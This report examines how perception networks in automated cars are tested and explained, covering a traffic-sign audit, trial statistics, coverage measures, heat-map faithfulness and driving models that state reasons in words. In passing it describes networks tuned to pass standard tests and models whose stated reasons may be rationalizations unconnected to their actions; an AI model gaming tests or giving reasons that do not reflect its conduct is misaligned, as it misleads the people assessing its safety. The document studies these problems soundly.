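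The result is much less secure for real rain on a road. The auditors used an image library that adds rain to existing photographs. Real rain also leaves drops on the lens and makes wet surfaces glare, and it may stop the car's detector from finding the sign at all. The trial skipped that detection step. Accuracy in real rain might be 60 per cent or 92 per cent. Testing a hundred times as many simulated images would shrink the margin of error to 0.16 points but tell the engineers no more about real rain. Alagarswamy and colleagues leave it to experts to judge whether the strength and structure of the drops are realistic. Photographing signs in heavy rain and comparing the scores would be a more direct check. The paper also gives no accuracy for the same images without rain, so readers cannot tell how many errors the rain caused.

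A supplier could also pass the test by training its network on the same simulated rain. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) warn of a similar problem on test tracks, where developers can tune a car so that it brakes for the standard dummies but not for pedestrians in different clothes. They want testers to prove that the dummies represent real road users. They also describe a change in vehicle regulation that makes such tuning harder. Older rules typically fix a test procedure with a few conditions and define a pass only for those conditions. Newer rules for automated driving set requirements over a range of conditions without limiting the test cases, and regulators may retest cars already on sale.

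The attack test is even less fully specified. The auditors used projected gradient descent, which changes pixel values step by step towards a wrong answer while keeping the total change within a budget. They give the budget as 0.3 but don't state the pixel scale or the norm (the rule for adding up the changes). If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the budget applies to each value separately, every value may move by up to 77 of the usual 255 levels, which anyone would notice. If the budget limits the square root of the summed squared changes, each value in a 32 by 32 pixel image could move by only about 1.4 levels on average, too little to see. A score of 21 per cent would be alarming if the changes were invisible, but less surprising if they were obvious. Alagarswamy and colleagues add that attacks on physical signs are the larger threat and more important to test.

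Requirement 33 has no metric. The auditors produced heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network's decision. They looked at 60 for each sign type and passed the network because the highlighted areas lay near the centre of the image. But the pictures are cropped around the sign, so a network that relied on the middle of every picture would pass whether it used the number on a speed limit sign or only the red ring. The chosen parameter would also allow a network to use only the ring, because its "and/or" wording makes colour alone enough. The auditors do not say what share of the highlighted area had to lie on the sign, or how many maps could look wrong before the network failed. They do suggest that an automatic test could measure how much the network relies on the background. If that test had a stated limit, two auditors would reach the same verdict, assuming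 that the heat maps are faithful.

Some requirements are easy to turn into a test. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives test cases for a requirement on the size and labelling of a dataset. A set of 11,000 images passes if every image is labelled and fails if only 9,500 are. The test requires no judgement, but it checks only the data, not the network.

### How many trials without a failure?

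A threshold of 90 per cent tolerates one error in ten. Safety requirements usually concern much rarer failures, which take far more tests to rule out. Suppose the taxi's network may fail to detect fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 in time to brake, and the engineers test it on n pedestrians without a single miss. If the true miss rate were p and the trials were independent, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers want this chance to be at most 5 per cent when p is at the limit:

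(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. For a limit of one miss in 10,000, the engineers need to test about 30,000 pedestrians with no misses. They can then claim with 95 per cent confidence that the network meets the limit. This means that a network with a miss rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that this network has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the limit.

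*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that ISO 21448 has the same rule for road tests. The distance to drive without a hazardous event is −ln(α) divided by the permitted rate of such events, where α is the accepted chance of passing a system that should fail. One of Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees mentioned a limit of one collision in a billion hours. With α = 0.05, a company would need three billion hours without a collision to pass that test, which would take a thousand taxis driving day and night about 340 years.

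The researchers Kalra and Paddock calculated how far cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability and concluded that companies could not afford it, according to *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026). Robotaxi fleets have since come closer to some of these distances. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash in 100 million miles, so demonstrating a rate at least that low takes about 300 million miles without one. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles with no driver. But a company collects most of those miles after it has launched the service, and it changes the software along the way, so each new version may fail where the old one did not.

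Good networks often fail a test that allows no misses. A network that misses one pedestrian in 20,000, half the allowed rate, has a 78 per cent chance of missing at least one in a test of 30,000. The engineers could decide beforehand to allow one miss, but they would then need about 47,400 pedestrians. They must not start with 30,000 and add the other 17,400 after seeing one miss, because a network exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. For this reason, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* rules out extending a test once it has begun.

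These calculations require independent trials, but misses in successive video images often share a cause, such as a dark coat. At ten images a second and three seconds per pedestrian, as before, 30,000 images make up 50 minutes of video and show only 1,000 people. If all 30 images of each person succeed or fail together, the engineers have only 1,000 trials and can claim only a miss rate below three in 1,000, which is 30 times weaker than the claim 30,000 independent images would support. Even those 1,000 trials are not fully independent if the team filmed everyone on one wet evening with one camera.

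The same effect could make the German rain result less precise. If the 2,580 images had shown 86 signs, 30 times each, the margin of error could have been as wide as 8.6 points instead of 1.6, though the network would still have failed with a pass mark of 90 per cent.

Requirement 30 of the German catalogue covers dependence between datasets. The auditors passed the network because the team had split its data into three sets with no image in common before training. They add that images from a video of one scene must not end up in different sets, because the network would then be tested on signs it had practically seen already. This could happen with their benchmark, whose training images come in series of about 30 photographs, each series showing one physical sign. A random split would spread photographs of the same sign across the three sets, even though the sets had no image in common.

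Test data also become less independent each time a team fails the test, retrains its network and retests it on the same 30,000 pedestrians. TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, includes statistical tests with independent data samples in its AI audit catalogue.

### Good averages and weak groups

The rain test used 2,580 images, which is exactly 60 times the number of sign types (43), so the auditors probably tested every type equally often. If so, the network could have scored 79 per cent by always recognising 34 of the 43 types and never recognising the other nine. Alagarswamy and colleagues report only the overall figure. Their threshold has the same problem, because a network could exceed 90 per cent while never recognising four types, which might include the stop sign.

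The taxi's engineers would face this with pedestrians. Suppose they compare two versions of the network on 10,000 people, 100 of them in wheelchairs (the numbers are invented):

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| People on foot found, of 9,900 | 9,702 (98.0%) | 9,752 (98.5%) |
| Wheelchair users found, of 100 | 40 (40%) | 10 (10%) |
| Everyone found, of 10,000 | 9,742 (97.4%) | 9,762 (97.6%) |

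If the requirement is to find 97 per cent of pedestrians, both versions pass, and B looks better because it finds 20 more in total. That total combines 50 more people on foot with 30 fewer wheelchair users.

The engineers can prevent this by setting a threshold for each group, but each threshold needs its own sample. By the 3/p rule, they need about 300 wheelchair users with no misses to show a miss rate below 1 per cent, and 30,000 to show one below one in 10,000. If one pedestrian in 100 uses a wheelchair, a team that films at random has to record three million pedestrians to get 30,000 wheelchair users. It would have to seek out wheelchair users instead, or stage or simulate the scenes and then show that the people in them resemble real ones.

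Testing every group under every condition also multiplies the number of trials. Five groups of pedestrians, four kinds of light and three kinds of weather make 60 combinations, so running 300 trials of each takes 18,000 trials. The German sample was too small to test each sign type separately and precisely. With 60 images of one type, a score of 79 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

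### What coverage counts

Engineers can't test every combination, so they want to measure how thorough a limited set of tests is. For conventional software they often use code coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. Code coverage is of little use for a neural network because every image goes through the same calculations, so processing a single photograph of an empty road runs nearly all the code.

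*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a unit that computes one number from the numbers in the previous layer, and a test set covers it if at least one input pushes that number above a threshold. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons covered. With a threshold of 0.75, all 10,000 test images from a collection of handwritten digits together covered 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in three networks. Lowering the threshold can raise these figures but cannot reduce them.

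Later researchers refined the count. One version divides each neuron's usual range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another checks whether the tests produce outputs outside that range. "Surprise" coverage measures how much the network's internal activity on the test inputs differs from its activity on the training data. A survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), lists more than a dozen such measures.

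The evidence that neuron coverage measures predict faults is weak. *DeepTest* (2017) supported neuron coverage by showing that it varied with the steering angle that driving networks produced. Coverage may therefore indicate how varied the tests are, but varied tests don't necessarily expose mistakes. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the main finding stated in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (2021) showed, in experiments on four datasets and five networks, that the diversity of the image features in a test set was a better guide to faults than neuron coverage, and that diversity can be measured without running the network being tested.

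*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reported a more mixed result. It repeated earlier experiments and confirmed that searching for inputs that raise coverage exposes fewer defects than gradient-based methods, which use the network's weights to calculate what input changes will mislead it. But retraining with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that the coverage search had found. Coverage may therefore help find some failures that other methods leave unrepaired, even if it is a poor measure of whether testing is complete.

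A more basic problem with NLC, a recent coverage measure, is that adding tests can lower it. NLC rises as the outputs of neurons vary more and vary together more. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that outputs +10 and −10 in two tests, a variance of 100. Two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce the variance to 62.5. NLC's developers avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest value was up to 10.42 per cent below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a team cannot use it to tell when to stop testing.

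Kim and colleagues argue that a test set's coverage is different from its ability to reveal faults. A set of only extreme cases may expose many faults and still cover little of normal driving. They recommend judging coverage measures by whether they respond to a variety of faults, including faults that researchers plant deliberately. Until a measure passes this test, a carmaker would have little reason to think that meeting a requirement like "the tests shall cover 90 per cent of neurons" made the car safer, even though the requirement would be precise and easy to check.

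Scenario coverage is closer to what drivers would recognise. Engineers list the scenarios in the ODD and count how many the tests include, so a scenario missing from the list doesn't lower the figure. One test also covers very little of a scenario, because a child can step out between parked cars at many distances and speeds.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) addresses variation within a scenario. Its method spreads test cases over the possible situations based on coverage and risk, excluding those in which no car could avoid a collision. If a vehicle passes every case, the tester certifies that it avoids collisions in a stated proportion of situations. To cover untested cases, the method assumes that failure is less likely in easier cases and in those with more neighbouring passes.

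Driving software may not behave consistently between test points, though brakes plausibly do. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) showed in experiments that an autopilot can pass a critical test and then fail a less critical one. None of the eight autopilots in the study behaved consistently enough for worst-case testing, in which engineers test only the hardest cases and infer the rest. A certified proportion is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the particular vehicle behaves consistently between test points.

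Combinatorial coverage measures how many combinations of conditions the tests include. Suppose the taxi's engineers vary light, weather, clothing and posture, with three options for each. There are 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests can include every pair of options, such as dusk with rain or rain with a dark coat. Engineers who use this two-way coverage assume that one condition or a pair of conditions causes most failures. The nine tests include only a third of the possible triples, so they may all pass if the network fails only when a dark coat, dusk and rain occur together.

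In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and colleagues (2026) try to predict how a network will perform under combinations of disturbances that nobody has tested. One of their five tasks uses the same German traffic signs as the audit, with 12,630 test images and a network that classifies 97.6 per cent of the unaltered ones correctly. They darkened and blurred the images and added video transmission errors, each at six levels including none, which gives 216 combinations. They ran the 91 that involve at most two disturbances and trained a second, simpler model on the results to predict the other 125. If the disturbances acted independently, they could multiply the separate scores, so a network that scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three individual disturbances would score about 0.5 under all three. Disturbances often interact, however, so the second model has to learn the interactions.

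Across the five tasks, they report an aggregate error of less than 7 per cent and that the method reduces computation by 60 to 80 per cent. The predictions were less accurate where all three disturbances were strong, with an error of up to 10.9 percentage points for that region as a whole. A network is also most likely to fall below a threshold in those conditions. The method looks useful for deciding what to test next, but an auditor would still have to run the test to reach a verdict near the threshold.

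Kim and colleagues mention another combinatorial measure, Input Domain Coverage, which counts combinations of features that a separate network has learned from the images. It correlates strongly with the number of faults found. But nobody chose those features, so a safety engineer may find it hard to connect one with a hazard such as a dark coat at dusk.

### When companies stop testing

Companies have to stop testing at some point, with or without a good measure of coverage. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries how they decide when to stop. They combined requirements, coverage figures, accident statistics for human drivers and mileage targets for each release stage, and none had a single threshold. Two relied partly on experience when the boundary was unclear, and two said that time and resources limited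 how much they tested. One said it is hard to say how much road driving is enough to call a system mature.

The interviewees described many ways of adding scenarios, from replaying recorded drives to generating new ones with AI, but reported no established method for deciding when the scenarios were complete or realistic enough. Nine interviews, seven of them with people the researchers reached through existing contacts, cannot represent a whole industry. Still, the companies include several large carmakers, and if one of them had an accepted method, an interviewee would probably have mentioned it.

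*WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a formal stopping rule for tests in simulators that use AI to generate the traffic scene. A team may stop when its most recent runs add little coverage and reveal few new kinds of failure, and the uncertainty interval around the estimated failure rate is narrow. The tests must also leave no gaps in the required scenario categories, and only a few runs may contain simulation errors. The team sets the tolerances itself. Meeting the rule indicates that further runs of this simulator are no longer informative, which can happen early if the simulator generates a narrow range of scenes.

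Auditors have meanwhile been working on what an audit should contain. BSI describes the 50 requirements as a first step towards a technical guideline. ZF, BSI and TÜV Informationstechnik planned a follow-up project to produce concrete test criteria by September 2024, according to the trade publication B2B Cyber Security. In January 2025, BSI's *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025) went to the United Nations working party on automated vehicles. BSI has also drafted A5, an audit framework for AI in any industry, and invited comments until the end of August 2026, according to usd's *A5* (2026).

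In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) list what any framework for auditing robustness should support, whatever the system. They selected 74 publications from 2,890 search results, derived 43 such "meta-requirements" and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81 per cent of the ratings were favourable, and the comments led to a 44th meta-requirement, on parts and services from outside suppliers.

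They also say that a robustness claim must state the system or component under assessment, its expected behaviour, the condition under which that behaviour must hold, and the criterion for accepting the result. For the German classifier, the claim would name the trained network, an accuracy above 90 per cent and the exact settings of the simulated rain. A pass would then apply only to that kind of rain and would not be evidence about fog. The claim for the attack test would have to include the missing norm and pixel scale. An auditor would still have to justify the 90 per cent threshold. Practitioners rated the list as sensible, but nobody has yet evaluated it in a real audit.

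## Requiring explanations of what a perception network sees

The German auditors accepted heat maps as an explanation of their network's decisions, but they did not say who would use the explanation or what for. An explanation is an account of why a network gave an output, such as a heat map, a rule or a sentence. It is faithful if it reflects what produced the output, rather than merely sounding plausible. Engineers, assessors, crash investigators and drivers all want explanations, but their purposes differ too much for one requirement to serve them all.

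### Four uses

An engineer investigating why a taxi's perception network missed a woman on a crossing wants to know what to fix. An explanation such as "her coat was dark" helps only if the coat actually caused the miss, so faithfulness matters most here. A requirement could oblige the supplier to name a suspected cause for each missed pedestrian in the test set and to show that the network detects the pedestrian once that cause is removed from the image, for instance by lightening a dark coat.

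To judge whether the evidence supports the safety case, an assessor needs a measurement over many images, since one image proves little. The assessor also needs a threshold for that measurement and evidence that the explanation method works. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), precise and correct explanations would let a certification authority assess a system with a proper understanding of its design, but concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct are still lacking.

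Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that crash investigators, who reconstruct the sequence of events, need more technical detail than the people in the car. The recorders in cars may not store enough of it. One type saves data only when an event such as an airbag deployment triggers it, and another runs continuously but records how the driver and the system interact. The useful requirement here is for the car to keep its camera images, the network's outputs and the software version for the last 30 seconds (an invented figure), so that engineers can replay the calculation and try any explanation method later.

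When a level 3 car prompts its driver to take over, the driver has little time, and a heat map would not help. The driver needs to know that perception has become unreliable and what to do, which a short sentence could convey. A requirement could set a deadline for the warning and the share of drivers in a trial who must respond correctly. A warning light might meet that requirement without showing an engineer why perception became unreliable.

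### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Engineers and assessors mostly use heat maps, and Grad-CAM is a standard way to make them. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed it for convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the image contains the pattern the filter responds to, such as a red curve. Filters in the last convolutional layer respond to complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and their feature maps still show roughly where each pattern is.

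Suppose a network reads a sign as "30 km/h". Grad-CAM takes the score y that the network gave this answer and calculates how much y would change if each number in the feature maps rose slightly. The average of these values over all Z cells of a feature map Aᵏ is that map's weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Grad-CAM then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU:

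L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Software enlarges L to the size of the image and shows it in colour. Here is an invented example with two feature maps of nine cells each and weights of 0.5 and −0.25:

| Row of the grid | First feature map | Second feature map | Heat map L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 2, 0 | 4, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Middle | 2, 8, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 4, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 2 |

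The top left cell, for example, comes to 0.5 × 0 − 0.25 × 4 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0.

Engineers can turn the heat map into a test with a measure from *Score-CAM* (2019), the share of the heat map's total that falls inside the box around the object. If the sign fills the top two rows and the bottom row shows its pole, the share is 7/10, or 70 per cent. A requirement could read: "In at least 95 per cent of correctly classified test images, at least 70 per cent of the Grad-CAM total shall fall on the sign."

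### What share is high enough?

In the example, 70 per cent is a poor result because the sign fills six of the nine cells, so a uniform heat map would score 67 per cent. The German audit's cropped images have the same problem. A better requirement would compare the share with the fraction of the image that the sign covers. If the sign covered 1 per cent of a full street scene, a share of 40 per cent would mean that the heat map was strongly concentrated on the sign.

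The share also depends on the method. *IS-CAM* (2020) compared six methods on 2,000 photographs and three networks. Grad-CAM's share was between 42 and 44 per cent, and the methods differed by less than a percentage point on any one network. But for object detectors, *G-CAME* (2023) reports a share of more than 65 per cent with its own method and 18.4 per cent with an older one, D-RISE. A threshold of 50 per cent would pass one and fail the other, so the requirement has to name the method and its settings. Otherwise, a supplier could choose whichever gives the highest share.

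### Heat maps that ignore the network

A high share means little if the method would produce much the same heat map for any network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised two checks for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working layer by layer towards the input. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so a faithful heat map should change greatly. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

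Grad-CAM passed, and so did plain gradients, which show how much a small change in each pixel would affect the score. Guided Backpropagation failed. It also calculates gradients but discards negative values as it works back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's, failed too. Their maps of a bird barely changed even when all the weights were random, and looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. A reviewer who saw such an outline of a traffic sign could easily mistake it for proof that the network had recognised the sign.

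Some results depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one. The bird stayed visible in its maps, but the pattern of positive and negative values soon bore no relation to the original. Grad-CAM's maps changed visibly, but by one standard index of image similarity they stayed about as close to the originals as the maps of the two methods that failed.

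Later researchers questioned what the checks prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight check with images of several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that random noise does very well on the check because it never resembles the original map. They also tried an occlusion test, which blurs the regions that a heat map marks as important and measures how far the network's score falls. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients on this test.

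Binder and colleagues give a reason for the conflict. Randomizing only the upper layers leaves the lower layers working as before. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake cannot affect the output, and a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after the randomization. Binder and colleagues agree that explanations should depend on the weights, but they warn against choosing or rejecting a method on this check alone. Occlusion tests also have weaknesses. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), their results vary with the size of the altered regions and with what replaces them.

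The taxi uses an object detector, but most of this work concerns classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the weight check to three detectors with four methods each and scored how much the maps changed on 15 images. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with every method and SSD scored 5. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with two methods but only 1 with Guided Backpropagation and a smoothed version of it. They conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the method. The scores are visual judgements, and Padmanabhan and colleagues describe Faster R-CNN as failing in one passage but count every method as passing in another. Still, a carmaker should not rely on Grad-CAM's pass from 2018, and should require the supplier to run the check on its own detector with a stated measure of change.

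### The right place and the wrong feature

Even a faithful heat map shows only where the network found its evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that a Grad-CAM map can locate a cat without making clear why the network called it a tiger cat. The maps are also coarse. In two of their networks, the map was a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so each cell is 16 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. A pedestrian 30 pixels tall would be about two cells high, which is too few to separate her coat from her legs.

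A network may therefore rely on the right part of the image but use a shortcut feature, one that accompanies the right answer in the training data but does not define it. A network trained on the German benchmark, which includes repeated photographs of the same signs, could learn to identify a particular 80 km/h sign by its dent. The heat map would be centred on the sign and could easily meet the 70 per cent requirement, but the network might misread an undamaged sign. Comparing the maps for "80" and "30" may not help. *CASE* (2025) reports that many such methods produce nearly identical maps for different labels.

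Shortcuts outside the object are easier to spot. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes an experiment in which a marker planted in the training images indicated the correct answer. The network trained on them classified 98 per cent of marked test images correctly but only 63 per cent of clean ones, while a normal network scored 83.5 and 86.5 per cent respectively. The highest point of the Grad-CAM map always fell on the marker in marked images, and it fell on the same spot in 92 per cent of clean images, although nothing was there. According to the textbook, this suggests that the network had become anchored to that spot. A bright region in a heat map therefore need not contain any visible evidence.

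The experimenters knew where the marker was, but a carmaker looking for an unknown shortcut would not. They also hardly needed the heat map, because the gap of 35 percentage points between the two test sets already revealed the problem.

A map that highlights the background is not necessarily a bad sign. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that a faithful map can fall outside the object if the network uses the surroundings. The stripes of a crossing may help a network recognise someone half hidden by a parked car. But if nearly all the pedestrians in the training data are on crossings, the network may come to depend on the stripes and miss people who cross elsewhere, as Elaine Herzberg did.

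Engineers can test this suspicion by erasing the stripes from the images and checking whether the network still detects the people. For signs, they can change "30" to "80" and nothing else in the image. A requirement could oblige the network to output 80 for at least 99 per cent of these altered images. A network that used only the red ring would fail, although it could have passed the German audit.

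Missed pedestrians are harder to explain with Grad-CAM, because an engineer needs to see what lowered the network's score for "pedestrian" and the map shows only what raised it. If the lamp post behind the woman lowered the score, its contribution would be negative, and ReLU would remove it from the map. Selvaraju and colleagues included ReLU because they wanted to see only the evidence for an answer, and their maps located objects less well without it.

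### Checking for concepts

Instead of asking where the evidence is, an engineer can ask whether the network uses a particular idea, such as "wheel". The best-known method for this is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018. Engineers collect some images with wheels and some without, and record the numbers that one layer of the network produces for each. They then find a boundary that separates the two groups of numbers. The direction v that crosses the boundary towards the wheel images represents the concept. For any image x, they calculate

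S(x) = ∇y(x) · v

where ∇y(x) shows how the score y responds to small changes in that layer's numbers. If S is positive, a small step towards "wheel" would raise the score.

Suppose S for the "pedestrian" score is negative in 180 out of 200 images of wheelchair users (again, invented numbers). Wheels would then seem to lower the network's pedestrian score, which would plausibly explain its misses. A requirement could limit how often S may be negative, but engineers have to think of wheels before they can test for them. The direction may also represent something else, such as asphalt, if most of the wheel images show a road. Engineers can repeat the calculation with random sets of images to check whether the result could be due to chance.

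The check also requires access to the network's internals, which a supplier may refuse, and engineers have to repeat it after every retraining. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, raise both objections against runtime monitors that read a network's internal values. They propose rules that describe the conditions in which the network fails and don't require access to its internals.

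### Readable rules for unreliable perception

Salvi and colleagues ran a publicly available detector, YOLOv5x6, on street images and recorded whether it missed anything. They described each image by eight conditions, including weather, type of road, time of day, brightness and contrast. A learning program used 6,127 images to sort these conditions into groups, each with a typical example called a prototype. The groups are "fuzzy", which means that an image can belong to one to a greater or lesser degree. For conditions o, a prototype p and a spread σ, the degree is

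μ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖²/σ²)

It is 1 at the prototype, 0.5 at a distance of σ and 0.1 at 3σ. Each group has a rule that predicts whether the detector will miss something in such conditions.

The program found ten groups and rated the detector unreliable in two of them. Both were on city streets, one on a clear night with very low brightness and contrast, and the other on an overcast day. Salvi and colleagues wrote both into the ODD as exclusions. A reviewer can read such an exclusion and object to it. But it gives single values, such as a brightness of 18.167, so the reviewer cannot tell whether the car may drive at a brightness of 25. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that one prototype may represent a set of conditions poorly.

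Calling the other eight groups "reliable" also overstates the network's performance, since they estimate that it misses about 23 per cent of images in those groups. For the safety case, they assume that the car meets a stopped car every 500 metres at 40 km/h, takes ten images a second and crashes after every miss. This gives about 0.0005 crashes per image, or 18 an hour. The figure is deliberately pessimistic, because their tracking software can compensate for several missed images, but a limit this loose could not support a realistic safety goal.

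They then used the rules as a runtime monitor within the restricted ODD and compared it with four others, one of which guessed at random. These are the results for hazardous misses, meaning those that could lead to a collision with a stopped car, as percentages of all images:

| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses left | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.15 | 0.23 | 43.1 |
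| Naive Bayes (a simple statistical model) | 0.22 | 0.35 | 39.1 |
| Decision tree | 0.11 | 0.38 | 39.6 |
| Neural network | 0.48 | 0.09 | 76.9 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.50 | 3.2 |

The fuzzy rules caught no hazardous misses. They raised few false alarms, but a monitor that never gave an alarm would raise none. The paper's abstract nevertheless says they improved safety more than the other monitors did. Salvi and colleagues argue that the rules had little left to catch because the ODD already excluded the worst conditions. But the neural network caught most of the hazardous misses in the same ODD, though it also needlessly rejected more than three-quarters of the images.

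The numbers are small, since 0.5 per cent of the roughly 2,300 test images is only about 11. The first two columns should add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images, but the totals range from 0.38 to 0.57. The fuzzy rules caught about 4 per cent of all misses. They look more useful for drafting an ODD than for protecting a car on the road. Because the eight conditions describe the scene and the picture, no rule could mention wheelchair users.

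### Can tested behaviour be enough?

Engineers disagree about whether a safety case needs explanations at all. SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), to which researchers and staff from Bosch, Volkswagen and ZF contributed, calls the lack of insight into AI decisions a "key blocking factor" for safety-critical uses. Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch write that when nobody understands how a network reaches its outputs, engineers can do little except run statistical tests on a black box, and that two networks with equal performance may have completely different weaknesses.

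Suppose two networks each find 98 per cent of pedestrians in a test set where nearly everyone is on a crossing. One recognises people by their bodies, while the other relies on the stripes of the crossing. Their scores would not reveal this difference, even if the test included 30,000 more pedestrians on crossings. If an explanation showed that the second network depends on the stripes, the engineers would know that its score does not apply to pedestrians away from crossings.

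*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) bases the argument for safety on uncertainty instead. Engineers should identify the sources of uncertainty, estimate them, work out how they spread and combine in the system, and reduce the total to a tolerable level. The safety case draws on tests, mathematical verification and runtime monitors. None of these steps requires explaining a particular decision. The paper also describes a design in which a monitor switches to conventional control software if the AI proposes an unsafe action, so that safety no longer depends on the AI component.

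They do not say that explanations are unnecessary. Borg and colleagues consider explainability particularly important to safety arguments, although they completed a safety case for SMIRK, whose networks do not explain their outputs. Their work shows that engineers can base a safety case on tested behaviour, at least for a simulated country road with one pedestrian.

Skeptics of explanations can reply that an explanation needs testing too. SafeTRANS itself asks how anyone would know that an explanation reflects what the model does, and whether a full account of the model's reasoning would be as complex as the model. If engineers erase the stripes to confirm that the network depends on them, the safety case will rely on the test result rather than the explanation.

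The other side replies that somebody first has to think of erasing the stripes. Uncertainty estimates do not remove this difficulty, because networks' confidence scores are typically inaccurate and become worse on data unlike the training data, according to Abrecht and colleagues. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) takes a quantitative approach but also warns that test results alone may not be enough to show that a component meets its numerical safety target. It adds evidence on whether the system is operating within its intended scope.

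Given their results in these checks, heat maps are better used to suggest tests than as proof. A carmaker could require its supplier to examine heat maps and concept scores for every group of pedestrians with a high miss rate, list the suspected shortcuts and test each one on altered images against a stated threshold. The supplier would then find some shortcuts it would otherwise have missed. But heat maps with nothing suspicious in them would not show that the network has no shortcuts, because a map looks the same whether the network is using the number on a sign or a dent beside it.

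## Driving models that state their reasons in words

Unlike a heat map, a sentence could name the feature a network relied on. Some driving models generate a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian" before generating a path. These are called vision-language-action models because one model takes in images, produces text and plans the car's movement.

### From images to a sentence to a path

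NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model of this kind. Software converts images from several cameras and the car's recent movement into tokens, which are lists of numbers that a language model can process like words. The language model then generates the reason one token at a time, and each token can depend on the images and the text so far. Another network, called a decoder, uses the results to calculate how the car should accelerate and steer, and outputs a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. The whole calculation takes 99 milliseconds.

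Reasons stated in words seem to be what engineers and assessors have been asking for. An engineer could read why the car slowed down, and an assessor could compare the stated reason with the video. *Alpamayo-R1* lists interpretability among the advantages of reasoning in text. It also reports that rewarding the model during training when its reason and its path agreed raised consistency by 37 per cent.

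But the decoder receives information from both the images and the text, so it can plan a path without using the sentence. The sentence may be a rationalization for a path that another part of the model produced. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 130 methods, says that text is easy to inspect and that its main weakness is its loose connection to action.

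A sentence like "slow down for the pedestrian" explains the car's behaviour only if it meets two requirements:

- The path must depend on the stated reason. This fails if the car would have slowed down whatever the sentence was.
- The stated reason must depend on what the cameras show. This fails if the model mentions a pedestrian at every crossing, whether or not anyone is there.

A model can meet either requirement without meeting the other, so engineers need a separate test for each.

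### Reversing the reason

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) carried out both kinds of test using four published models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5. To test whether the path depends on the reason, they edited the model's reason, kept the images the same and had the model plan again.

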